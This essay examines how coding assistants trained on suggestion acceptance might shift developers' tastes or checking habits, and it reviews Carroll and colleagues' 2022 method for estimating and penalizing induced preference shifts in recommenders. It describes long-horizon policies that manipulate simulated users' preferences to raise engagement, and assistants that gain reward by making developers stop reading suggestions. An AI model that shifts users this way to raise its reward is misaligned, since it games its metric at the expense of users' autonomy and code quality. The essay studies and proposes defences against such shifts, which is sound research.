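# Penalizing induced preference shifts in coding assistants trained on suggestion acceptance

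## How accepted suggestions become a training signal, and why that may change developers

A coding assistant is software that proposes code while a developer works, and most today run on a large language model. The simplest function of an assistant is completion. When the developer pauses, the model predicts what should come next at the cursor and shows it in the file as grey text. The text becomes part of her code if she presses Tab and disappears if she types something else. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, completion is the most widely used feature of Copilot, the company's assistant.

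Vendors log which suggestions developers accept and which they pass over, and some vendors train the next version of the model on that log. A model trained this way scores better when developers accept more of its suggestions. Acceptance can rise because the model fits what developers want, or because developers change what they want or how closely they check the suggestions. Recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos in a feed, have the same problem. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating before deployment how a system would change its users' preferences, and penalizing the unwanted part of that change in training.

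### What the editor records

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists the events that Copilot's editor plugin reported to GitHub in early 2022. The plugin recorded when a completion appeared, whether the developer accepted it and how many characters it had. It then checked the file after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes to see whether the accepted text was still there, either unchanged or with less than a third of it altered. Such a log can be used to calculate the acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions shown that were accepted (27% in that study), and retention, which is how much accepted code is still in the file after a set time.

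GitHub's researchers also matched the log to a survey. Of all their measures, including those of retention, the acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive developers felt. The correlation was only 0.24, and feeling productive is not the same as writing good code, but the finding helps explain why the acceptance rate became a natural thing to optimize.

Rejection is harder to detect than acceptance, because a developer can reject a completion just by continuing to type. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues at the editor maker JetBrains count a completion as cancelled only if the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, since these actions are more likely to signal annoyance. But when they train a model on the data, they put ignored and cancelled completions into one negative class. Their system shows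 developers 31% of the completions it generates, and developers accept 31% of those, or about one in ten of all completions generated.

Some logs also record what developers do with a suggestion after accepting it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a log from 113 developers at a large technology company that includes the changes they made to accepted code before the next suggestion appeared. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports a "Strong Acceptance rate" of 49.1% for a completion tool for automation scripts. This rate does not count suggestions that users accepted and then deleted.

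### From log to reward

Standard benchmarks for code models check whether the code runs and passes hidden tests. Developers may also want things like readable code or a suggestion that stops at a natural place. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) gives this as the reason training on users' preferences has become popular for completion models. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different suggestions, each outcome gets a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Training adjusts the policy, which is the rule the system uses to decide what to show, if anything, given the code around the cursor.

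Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a small worked version from the company behind the Cursor editor. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion exactly when its chance of acceptance is above one in four. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things. The simple version is enough to see the trouble, however. The developer enters the formula only through *p*, and whatever raises *p* raises the reward by the same amount.

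### One developer, three ways to a higher acceptance rate

Take a developer who works in Python and writes plain loops. To collect the names of active users she writes four lines:

```python
names = []
for user in users:
    if user.active:
        names.append(user.name)
```

The assistant keeps offering her a compact form that does the same job:

```python
names = [user.name for user in users if user.active]
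```

These are two idioms, meaning two correct ways to write code that does the same thing. Suppose, using invented figures, that she accepts the compact form one time in five in her first month and three times in five half a year later. Under the reward above, the policy's average reward for showing it rises from −0.05 to 0.35.

Perhaps she has not changed at all, and the model now fits her better. It has been trained on her rejections, so it offers loops where she wants them and keeps the compact form for the short, simple cases where she always found it handy.

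Perhaps she has changed her mind. After seeing a few hundred compact lines in her own files, she can read them at a glance, and her old loops have begun to look long-winded. She would now write the compact form even with the assistant switched off.

Alternatively, she may have stopped reading the suggestions closely. They have been right often enough that she glances at their general shape and presses Tab. In that case, she likes the compact form no better than before and would still choose the loop if a colleague showed her the two versions side by side.

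The log entry and the 0.75 are the same each time. Measuring retention catches a completion that she accepts and deletes a moment later, but it can't show whether she kept the compact line because it suits her or because she never looked at it. The last check in GitHub's 2022 list came ten minutes after acceptance, and a bug in an unread line can easily take longer than that to surface.

The acceptance rate can also rise because the assistant shows fewer suggestions. De Moor's team tested a filter that hides completions the developer would probably reject. For Kotlin, one of the programming languages tested, the acceptance rate was 47.6% higher than in the group without the filter, while the share of code that came from completions was 13.9% lower, though that drop was not statistically significant. So a higher acceptance rate is weak evidence that the assistant has become more useful, and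 even weaker evidence that the developer has changed.

An ordinary log doesn't record what a developer is doing when a suggestion appears, which has a lot to do with whether she accepts it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, draw on a study in which 21 programmers reviewed their Copilot sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions. A model predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy without these labels and 83.6% with them. Labelling in hindsight may have inflated the second figure, but the gap is large.

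In usage logs, acceptances come in streaks. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), a developer's recent acceptances were the strongest predictor of the next one, which the paper calls a "momentum effect". Jiang and colleagues likewise found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted more in the preceding week, and they read this as a feedback loop of satisfaction and trust. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if some developers had simply liked the assistant more from the start. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3% of the developers surveyed said that their reliance on AI tools had grown since they first adopted them, and 14.5% said that it had fallen. This suggests that developers change over time, but they would also report more reliance if the tools had improved.

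### Preference, baseline and induced shift

Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms, most of which come from Carroll and colleagues. A preference is the value a user places on each option at a given time. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the user's choices with a choice model, an assumed formula that links preferences to choices. For the developer with the loops, the preference is how much she values the compact form relative to the loop once she has read both. That preference changes if she comes to like the compact form. If researchers use a choice model that assumes she reads suggestions, they will mistake pressing Tab without reading for the same change.

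The developer's preferences can also change without the assistant, for example because her colleagues write compact code or her team adopts a style guide. Suppose that in a careful side-by-side comparison she would have chosen the compact form 10% of the time in January and 60% in July, and that without the assistant she would have reached 30% by July. The change from 10% to 30% is the baseline. The other 30 percentage points are the induced preference shift, the part of the change that the assistant's policy caused. A researcher could measure the 60% by asking her to compare the two forms. The 30% can't be measured because she did use the assistant, so the researcher has to estimate it or replace it with an assumption.

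Habituation is a broader term for any lasting change in how a developer responds to suggestions that results from using the assistant, whether in taste, skill or care. Developers are habituated if they have come to prefer compact code, stopped checking it, or lost the ability to write it unaided.

A coding assistant could shift a developer's taste with or without a training incentive to do so. A policy that often offers the compact form, because that form is common in the code it learned from, could shift her taste through exposure alone. A long-horizon reward, which adds up acceptances over many months, creates an incentive to shift it, because a policy that makes her easier to please in March then collects more reward in June. Carroll and colleagues describe this incentive in recommenders trained for long-term engagement, where some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Myopic training,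 which scores each suggestion by itself, removes the direct incentive but not the influence. In their simulation, myopic recommenders also shifted users' preferences, though less.

### Why a shift may be welcome

Induced shifts are not always harmful. The compact form may suit the job better, and her colleagues may find it easier to read. Developers also learn from assistants. *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) reports interviews from 2023 with 16 professional developers, nearly all of whom used chatbots rather than completions. Fourteen described learning new technologies or skills from the assistant, and two said it had shown them best coding practices. One had not used the database system MySQL for a long time, and ChatGPT reminded him of a type of query he had forgotten. Four of the 16 also said the assistant got in the way of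 learning.

Sixteen interviews about chatbots don't show how often code completions teach developers anything, but they do illustrate the drawback of a crude penalty. If the designer penalizes every change from the developer's January preferences, the assistant loses reward for teaching her something she would have been glad to know. Carroll and colleagues identify some ways preferences could develop over time that a designer has reason to trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalize distance from those. They don't try to define which preference changes are good or bad, and they accept that their method will also penalize some harmless policies.

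### The question, and what anyone has tested

A designer who trains a completion policy on acceptance or retention faces three difficulties in estimating the preference shift it induces and penalizing that shift in training. First, habituation changes a developer's skill and care as well as her taste, and Tab presses don't distinguish these changes. Second, there is no direct baseline, because nobody can log the same developer over the same months both with and without an assistant. Third, code written with assistants can return as training data for later models, so public code that might have served as an outside standard drifts toward what assistants write.

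No published work appears to have applied a shift penalty to a coding assistant. Carroll and colleagues tested theirs on simulated users of a recommender. Cursor and GitHub, in describing their training, mention rewards for useful suggestions but no term for changes in the developer.

The closest recent work is theory about chat systems. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, separates the score gap between two models in a live test into how much better the new model handles the same requests and how much the requests have changed because users adapted. In Li's invented example, two models draft emails. They do equally well on routine emails, but on difficult ones the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. Yet over two rounds the new model scores lower, about 81% against about 87%, because excellent first drafts encourage users to come back with harder tasks. A model can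 also raise its score by steering users toward easy requests.

Li assumes that the chance of success on any given request stays fixed and only the mix of requests changes. The developer with the loops has the same task in July as in January, but her chance of accepting the same line has changed. Li's argument therefore supports the general worry that a success measure can rise because users change, but it doesn't cover the change in taste or attention that matters for completions.

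The evidence on coding assistants is indirect. Simulation and theory can show that a penalty works if developers behave as modeled. Company reports show what vendors reward. Usage logs and experiments with developers bear on whether and how they habituate. Studies of public code and of retraining bear on whether any fixed standard remains to measure developers against.

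## The original method and its test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues designed their method for a company that has logs from an existing recommender and is thinking of deploying a new one. The company fits a model of its users to the logs. It uses this model to predict how the new recommender would change users' preferences, and to simulate users when training the new recommender with the penalty.

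### Slates, choices and hidden preferences

At each time step, the recommender shows the user a slate (a list of items such as videos), and the user picks one item. The policy chooses each slate based on all earlier slates and choices.

The method describes each item by a list of numbers, x, and the user's preferences at time t by a list of the same length, uₜ. Engagement, x·uₜ, is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it stands for the value the user gets from the item. For example, if the first number measures how much a video is about cooking and the second how much it is about politics, a user with preferences (0.9, 0.1) gets 0.9 from a pure cooking video and 0.1 from a pure political one.

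For the choice model, Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit, in which the chance of picking an item grows exponentially with its engagement:

P(x | slate, uₜ) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β x·uₜ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how consistently the user picks what she values most. If a slate holds equal amounts of an item worth 1 to her and an item worth 0, she picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4.

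A user's internal state, zₜ, consists of her preferences and everything else that affects her behaviour in the long run, such as what she expects the feed to show her next. The recommender influences her because her next internal state depends on both the current one and the slate she has just seen. A researcher who knew exactly how the internal state changes could use standard formulas to get the best possible estimate of her preferences from her choices. Carroll and colleagues use that estimate as a benchmark, but their method doesn't require this knowledge.

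### Estimating preferences from logged choices

The estimator is a small transformer, the kind of neural network that large language models use. It takes a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a belief about her next preferences, meaning a probability for each value they could have. The log has no true preferences to train the network on, so the choice model converts the belief into something the log does have, which is a choice:

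P(next choice | next slate, history) = Σ over u of P(next choice | next slate, u) × P(u | history)

Training compares this prediction with the item the user picked and adjusts the network to make that item more probable. If a user keeps picking cooking videos from mixed slates, the network can predict her choices well only by outputting a belief that she values cooking. The belief need not change if she picks them because the slates contain little else, since the choice model already accounts for that.

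To predict a user's tenth choice, the network also has to account for how the first nine slates affected her preferences. It therefore learns how preferences change without anyone specifying the rules. In earlier simulations of recommenders, researchers wrote those rules by hand.

The method still assumes a choice model, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that it could work without that assumption. Some algorithms learn the choice model and how preferences change together, but the standard one assumes linear dynamics and a hidden state of known size. The researchers don't expect real users to meet either condition.

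### Predicting the effect of a new policy

With a trained estimator, the designer can simulate a policy that no user has met. Algorithm 1 in the paper does this as follows:

1. The network reads a user's logged history and outputs a belief about her next preferences.
2. The new policy picks a slate for her, given the same history.
3. The choice model combines the belief and the slate into a probability for each item, and the program draws one item as her simulated choice.
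4. The program adds the slate and the choice to her history and repeats the steps until it reaches the time of interest.
5. The program runs many such futures and averages the beliefs.

After a few steps, the history contains sequences of slates that don't appear in the log, so the forecast depends on how well the network generalizes. Carroll and colleagues expect it to generalize better when the log comes from many different recommenders.

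This forecast starts from the user's current preferences, which the old recommender has influenced. The penalty instead needs an estimate of what she would prefer now if a safe policy had picked her slates from the beginning. Algorithm 2 produces this estimate with two more networks. One infers her initial preferences from her later choices, and the other learns to reconstruct her actual history from those inferred preferences. The algorithm then runs the simulation from time zero, with the safe policy picking her slates.

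The backward network recovers only a user's initial preferences, not what the user expects from the feed, which may differ between users with the same preferences. Carroll and colleagues simplified the method in their experiments. Because their safe policy shows the same slate at every step, they could train a network to output the preferences for any time step directly, without simulating choices. These estimates were still somewhat less accurate than the forward forecasts.

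### Safe shifts and the distance from them

The simplest safe shift is no change, so the user keeps her initial preferences, u₀. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude. A recommender that optimized for it alone would favor recommendations that keep users' preferences unchanged.

They call their other safe shift "natural preference shifts". Ideally, it would describe a user who could see all content and choose from it freely. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substitute one whose slates come from a random recommender. Random slates still influence her, but they don't follow any goal or respond to what she does. Below, nₜ is the preferences she would have at time t under the random recommender. Both baselines are open to objection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight objectives for changing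 preferences and found flaws in every one.

The distance between the shift a policy induces and a safe shift vₜ is

D(u, v) = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks under the policy and E means the average over possible futures. The first product is what the item is worth to the user with the preferences the policy has given her. The second is what the same item would be worth to her with the safe preferences. If a policy has turned a lover of cooking videos into a follower of political ones and now shows her politics, the first product is high, the second is low, and D is large.

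D registers a change in a user's preferences only to the extent that it affects the value of the items she picks. It can also be negative, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. For example, suppose preferences and items are compass directions, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. If a user's preferences turn from north to east while the policy shows her items that point northeast, each item is worth 0.71 to her before and after, so D stays at zero despite the change. If the policy shows her items that point east, each one is worth 1 by her new preferences and 0 by her old ones, so D grows by 1 at every step. The policy is therefore penalized for showing a changed user items that she would not otherwise have wanted, while a change it doesn't exploit can go unpenalized. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could easily substitute another measure.

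### The penalized objective

The training objective adds up engagement and subtracts a weighted distance from each of the two safe shifts:

Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ] − w₁D(u, u₀) − w₂D(u, n)

Writing out the distances gives

Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − w₁(xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·u₀) − w₂(xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·nₜ)]

and collecting the terms gives

Σₜ E[(1 − w₁ − w₂) xₜ·uₜ + w₁ xₜ·u₀ + w₂ xₜ·nₜ]

So subtracting D amounts to scoring each chosen item by three sets of preferences: those the user has now, those she started with, and those she would have had under the random recommender. A policy does best by finding items that score well on all three. If w₁ + w₂ < 1, dividing the expression by (1 − w₁ − w₂) doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives the form in the paper, where current engagement has a weight of 1. The experiments weighted all three scores equally, which corresponds to w₁ = w₂ = ⅓.

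The objective subtracts D, but Algorithm 3, the pseudocode for generating training data, adds it. As written, the pseudocode would reward the policy for moving users away from the baseline. The results below are consistent with subtracting D.

Training runs inside the learned model of users. At each step the program simulates a user's choice and estimates her current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under the random recommender. It then computes the reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. The policy is not used with real users until the designer is satisfied with it.

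### The simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because real people's true preferences aren't available to check an estimate against. A fixed log also can't show how people would respond to a new policy. The learned model had access only to slates and choices, as it would with a real log.

The simulation represents preferences and items as directions on a circle, as in the compass example. A slate is a mix of directions rather than a list of separate items. The users start with similar tastes, spread around 130° with a standard deviation of 20°.

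The rule for how preferences change is adapted from a 2021 paper by the economist Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. A simulated user expects future slates to be an exaggerated version of the current one, and she tends to adopt preferences that would let her enjoy them. When she evaluates new preferences, she gives a weight of 0.9 to the expected items' value under her current preferences and 0.1 to their value under the new ones. Slates full of one kind of item can therefore shift her preferences toward it.

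The simulation also rewards the policy for shifting users' preferences. How consistently users choose depends on where their preferences lie on the circle, with β peaking at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. Users near 270° nearly always pick what they value most, so a policy can get more engagement from them. Under the random recommender, most users drift toward 80°. To increase long-run engagement, a policy has to move them toward 270° instead.

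The log held 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, and 7,500 of them were used for training. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random from a set of slates, each dominated by one type of content. In the other half, it showed the random recommender's evenly mixed slate 80% of the time. The estimator therefore had plenty of data close to the baseline it later had to predict. A company that has never shown its users random slates would have much less of this data.

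Carroll and colleagues trained the policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and let each policy choose among six types of slate. The long-horizon policies counted future engagement almost in full, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop.

### How well the estimator worked

The estimator predicted users' next preferences on histories it had not seen about as well as the ideal method that knew the true rules. It also predicted well how preferences would develop across the whole group under the random recommender.

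Carroll and colleagues then gave the estimator a wrong choice model, in which β varied around the circle differently than it did for the simulated users. The estimates were still reasonably accurate, though they got worse as the errors in β grew. The wrong model also predicted choices less accurately, so a company could check its choice model's predictions against real data and improve the model. But even in the wrong model, users weigh everything on the slate and differ only in how consistently they follow their preferences, so the test doesn't cover people who choose without looking.

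### What the penalty did

In the first set of training experiments, the policies learned directly from the simulated users, and the scores were calculated using the true rules of preference change. The table gives total engagement for the items users chose, measured under each of the three sets of preferences.

| Items valued by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
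|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under the random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences toward 270°. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences.

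The penalty greatly changed the long-horizon policy. Its items were now worth 6.21 by users' initial preferences and 5.28 by their current preferences, so D from the initial-preference baseline was negative. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. A company that already uses a myopic policy would lose less, about 8%.

Without the penalty, long-horizon training had a lower sum than myopic training. Adding the penalty reversed this ranking, because a policy that looks ahead can avoid slates that would shift users later. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalized myopic policy's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

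However, the sum is weak evidence that users were better off. The penalized policies had an advantage because they were trained to maximize it, and a high score shows only that the optimization worked, not whether the sum captures what is good for users. For evidence of that, Carroll and colleagues rely on plots of users' preferences over time. The unpenalized long-horizon policy gathers preferences in one small region of the circle, while the penalized one leaves them closer to the two baselines. They find the clustering worrying and ask what it would mean if the circle were a political spectrum.

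### Training and scoring with the learned model

A real company wouldn't know the true rules of preference change, so in the second set of experiments Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon policies in the learned model and used the same model to estimate the scores. The table compares the estimated sums with the true ones.

| Long-horizon policy | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
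| Penalized, trained on the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained in the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained in the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

A company could produce only the third and fourth rows. The learned model was good enough for training, since the penalized policy trained in it reached a true sum of 15.52, almost as high as that of the policy trained on the users themselves.

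The model was less reliable for scoring policies. For the unpenalized policy in the third row, the estimated sum was more than double the true one. Most of the error came from the value of the chosen items under the random-recommender baseline, which the model estimated at 1.48 when it was actually −1.83. A designer who trusted the estimate would have thought the policy much less harmful than it was. The errors for the penalized policies were smaller and in the opposite direction. This may be because an unpenalized policy takes users further from anything in the log, so the model has to extrapolate. If so, the estimates are least accurate for the policies that most need checking.

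The estimates correctly place both penalized policies well ahead of both unpenalized ones, which is the comparison Carroll and colleagues care about most. They stress that the estimates keep the policies in the right order, but the order within each pair is wrong. Of the two penalized policies, the one trained in the learned model is slightly better by the estimates but slightly worse in truth. Of the two unpenalized policies, compared on plain engagement, the one trained in the learned model scores 6.49 to the other's 5.58 by the estimates, but its true score is 6.40 to the other's 7.49. When one model both trains and grades a policy, the policy will tend to learn whatever the model overrates. A company could use such estimates to spot a policy that shifts users a great deal, but not to choose between two candidates with similar scores.

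### What the simulation can show

The experiment shows that if people choose roughly as the choice model assumes and the log is varied enough, a designer can learn enough about shifting preferences from choices alone to train a policy that avoids most of the shift. It doesn't show that real recommenders manipulate anyone, because Carroll and colleagues built the environment so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender. They acknowledge that not every real setting is like that.

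Later theory gives some support to the idea that shifts can happen without any such design. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) analyses a recommender that treats its users' preferences as fixed even though they drift toward what it recommends. The more the recommender sticks to what has worked instead of trying other items, the more it can polarize its users. But the model assumes this drift, so the result doesn't show how strong the effect is in practice.

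Carroll and colleagues also point out that better data might not be enough, because different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices. When they do, no one can tell from a log which belief is right. This caused no trouble in the simulation, where preferences were points on a circle and the network could output only a few bell-shaped curves around it, but people's preferences don't have such a simple form. Comparing choice models by how well they predict choices doesn't help either, since the rival explanations predict equally well.

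Another limit is that simulated users have to pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a "none of these" option but didn't test it. Developers reject most code completions, so that option would account for most of the data from a coding assistant.

They expect real users to be more complicated in other ways too. People's preferences may change because their beliefs about the world change, and capturing that could take far more, and more varied, data. The method's "preferences" also only summarize how someone chooses at a given moment, which may differ from her long-term goals.

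### Tests on real user data since 2022

No one appears to have published a test of the full method on real users. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) explains that this is difficult because comparing policies requires knowing how users would have reacted to items they never saw, which existing logs don't record. The paper's own experiment takes profiles of 100 users and 100 films from real ratings on the website MovieLens, then simulates how the users' profiles would change under different policies.

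There is better evidence for one part of the method, simulating users under a new policy. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, modelled how new YouTube Music users behave when the service asks about their tastes. They report that the model reliably predicted how new algorithms would perform once Google deployed them. But it covers only behaviour while people are getting started with the service, and a model can predict that behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the preferences behind it.

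The choice model looks weaker. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, simulated film viewers with several choice models and compared the results with what people watched of their own accord. They concluded that using one choice model for everybody is too naive. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) cites a field experiment in which recommendations changed what users believed about films, and those beliefs predicted what they went on to watch. The logit model in the original experiment leaves out such beliefs because it assumes users know what each item is worth to them. If a recommendation only convinced someone that a film was good, the estimator would record a change in her taste.

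It is also hard to tell from real data what caused a shift. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) fits a model of changing preferences to real data, but Lankireddy and colleagues note that it deals mainly with changes from outside the recommender. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a content platform, a temporary campaign led to lasting changes in what people watched. The study attributes these changes mostly to the recommender, which learned from users' responses to the campaign and then matched content to users better. The method of Carroll and colleagues could in principle separate better matching from a change in taste, because it accounts for what each slate offered, but the log would have to include everything users saw as well as what they picked.

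Some researchers have replaced hand-written user models with language models. In one test in *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films, and after about 20 pages of recommendations they tended to rate those genres higher. The result resembles an induced preference shift, but the language models' training text contains many descriptions of people growing to like what is familiar, and the models may have reproduced that pattern. The paper calls for further validation.

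The random recommender may be the hardest part of the method to find in real data. KuaiRand, a public dataset of video recommendations, contains random items, but the platform inserted them one at a time into otherwise normal lists, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Category Means Move*. No user in the dataset therefore received only random recommendations over time.

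## Restating the method for code completions

To use the 2022 method on a coding assistant, a designer must define the slate, the choice and the preferences behind that choice. The designer also needs a choice model that fits developers and a safe preference shift to compare induced shifts with.

### From a slate to a single suggestion

A recommender shows a slate of many items, but a completion tool shows at most one suggestion, so the policy determines whether to offer anything and what to offer. The developer can accept the suggestion, reject it or type something else. Carroll and colleagues' choice model also covers a slate of one if it includes the "none of these" option they suggested.

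A developer's response to a single suggestion reveals less about her preferences than a choice from a slate would. If a viewer picks one video out of ten, she probably values it more than the other nine. A developer who accepts a line probably values it more than what she would have typed herself, which is unknown. Rejections can be more informative, because she then writes her own version. The log that Jiang and colleagues studied includes the code developers wrote between suggestions, so a researcher could see that someone turned down the compact form and wrote a loop. The log also records what share of each suggestion the developer accepted, but the original model doesn't account for partial acceptance.

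The method suits an editor better than a video feed in one way, because a coding assistant can show nothing while a feed always has to show something. The JetBrains system described earlier withholds more than two-thirds of the completions it generates. The code a developer writes when no suggestion is on the screen is evidence of what she prefers without one.

The random recommender is harder to adapt to code completions. Random text would not run, so the designer would have to generate several correct versions of a line and show one of them at random.

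### Taste, and what else decides

For code, the numbers that describe items and preferences could measure how compact a line is, how long its names are or whether it calls a library. The engagement formula then measures how much the developer likes an idiom. This works well when two idioms do the same job and the developer can choose either.

She often can't choose by taste alone. Her team's style guide may forbid the compact form, or the project may have to run on an old version of the language. She may also like compact code in general but want a loop today so she can inspect each step while looking for a bug. If she rejects the compact form in any of these cases, her taste hasn't changed.

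Jiang and colleagues' comparison of accepted and rejected suggestions shows how much besides taste can vary. Accepted suggestions tended to come from projects with a higher past acceptance rate, files with less code before the cursor, and older versions of the editor. The company would not reveal which model produced each suggestion, but it confirmed that newer editor versions corresponded to newer models. Developers with similar tastes may gather in the same projects, so these patterns don't prove that the project itself affects acceptance. Still, a choice model with no term for the project could show a false change of taste whenever a developer switched projects.

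A designer could reduce this error by running the baseline simulation with the same projects and tasks, so that their effects cancel. This does not work if the assistant also changes which tasks developers take on, as Li's theory of chat systems assumes.

The concept of a user's internal state applies well to code completions. It would include a developer's preferences, how much she trusts the suggestions, how quickly she reads each idiom and how well she could write the code alone. The last three affect what she accepts but are not preferences, so the choice model has to account for them too.

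### A model of acceptance

Suppose a developer's decision to press Tab depends on how much she likes the idiom, how much typing the suggestion saves and how much work it takes to check. If p is her chance of accepting, a simple model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = u + s − c

where u is her taste for the idiom relative to what she would otherwise write, s is the typing saved and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the log-odds of acceptance, which is 0 when p is one half and grows as acceptance becomes more likely. This is the logit model from the original experiment, applied to a suggestion worth u + s − c and a "none of these" option worth 0, with β set to 1.

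Mozannar and colleagues also treat time as central. They define the value of showing a suggestion as its effect on the total time it takes to write a piece of code, though they consider this infeasible to compute at present. Checking suggestions can take up a good part of that time. *Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming* (2023), a study of problems that Copilot users reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow, concludes that checking can be slow when a suggestion is complex or the user has little experience in the area.

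The effort of checking, c, can fall because the developer has become more skilled or because she has become less careful. With practice she reads compact lines faster, so a full check takes less work. Skimming also takes less work, but she misses more. In both cases c falls and u stays the same.

### Two histories, one log

The developer from the opening example accepted the compact form 20% of the time in her first month and 60% half a year later. In the model, her log-odds rose from −1.4 to 0.4, an increase of 1.8. The table gives two explanations for this increase, again with invented figures.

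| | First month | Later, if taste changed | Later, if checking changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for the compact form (u) | −1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Typing saved (s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cost of checking (c) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Log-odds of acceptance | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of acceptance | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of choosing it over a loop after reading both | 27% | 69% | 27% |

The bottom row uses only u, because typing and checking no longer matter once both versions are written and she has read them. This is the row the designer cares about, and the acceptance log doesn't contain it.

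More data of the same kind would not help, since acceptances depend only on the total u + s − c. A designer who attributes 1.1 of the increase to taste and 0.7 to checking will fit the log exactly as well as one who divides the same total differently. An estimator that treats the effort of checking as fixed will attribute the whole increase to taste. Yet the two explanations call for different responses. If the programmer has come to like compact code, the designer may decide to change nothing. If she has stopped reading the suggestions, offering her more loops won't help, because she will accept those unread too.

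The designer can learn a little more by comparing idioms. If the developer has become careless in general, she should accept more of everything, including forms she has always disliked. If she accepts only the compact form more often, general carelessness is an unlikely cause. But she may have learned to read that form faster, which would reduce the effort of checking it without changing her taste. To rule this out, the designer has to assume that checking effort changes by the same amount for every idiom, which can't be confirmed from the log.

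The difficulty also arises outside code. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and her level of rationality from her behaviour without making normative assumptions. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) explains that, as a practical result, it becomes hard to tell whether a system that keeps retraining on user data has learned something about its users, whether the users have changed, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

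A change in how carefully a developer checks suggestions can also change which code she prefers. Franklin and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer activities they find easier, and that behaviour often creates preferences as well as resulting from them. A developer might accept compact lines unread in spring, learn to read them over the summer and like them by autumn. Her acceptance rate could rise steadily throughout, for a different reason at each stage.

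### Data that could separate taste from checking

Reading time is the most direct evidence about checking. If the developer used to take three seconds to press Tab and now takes half a second, she is probably checking less carefully, even if she also likes the idiom more. But the pause before Tab doesn't include all of the checking. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of how programmers spend their time with Copilot, found that they often accept a suggestion first and check it afterwards. A developer who has learned to read the idiom at a glance would also pause only briefly, so reading time alone can't separate skill from carelessness. The number of bugs she lets through would help distinguish them.

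Later edits show whether a developer is happy with the code she accepted. If she still prefers loops and accepted the compact form without reading it, she may rewrite it when she comes back to the file, but if she never comes back, there will be no edit. Jiang and colleagues had data on edits only until the next suggestion was triggered, which could be far too early to catch such a rewrite.

The code she writes without help is the best evidence of her taste. If she has come to like the compact form, she should use it more when the assistant is silent or switched off, whereas if she has only stopped checking suggestions, she should still use loops heavily in her own code. But a file that already contains many compact lines gives her a reason to write more of them, whatever she prefers. Also, if the assistant is always on, much of what she types by hand will be code she wrote after rejecting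 a suggestion, which overstates how often she disagrees with it.

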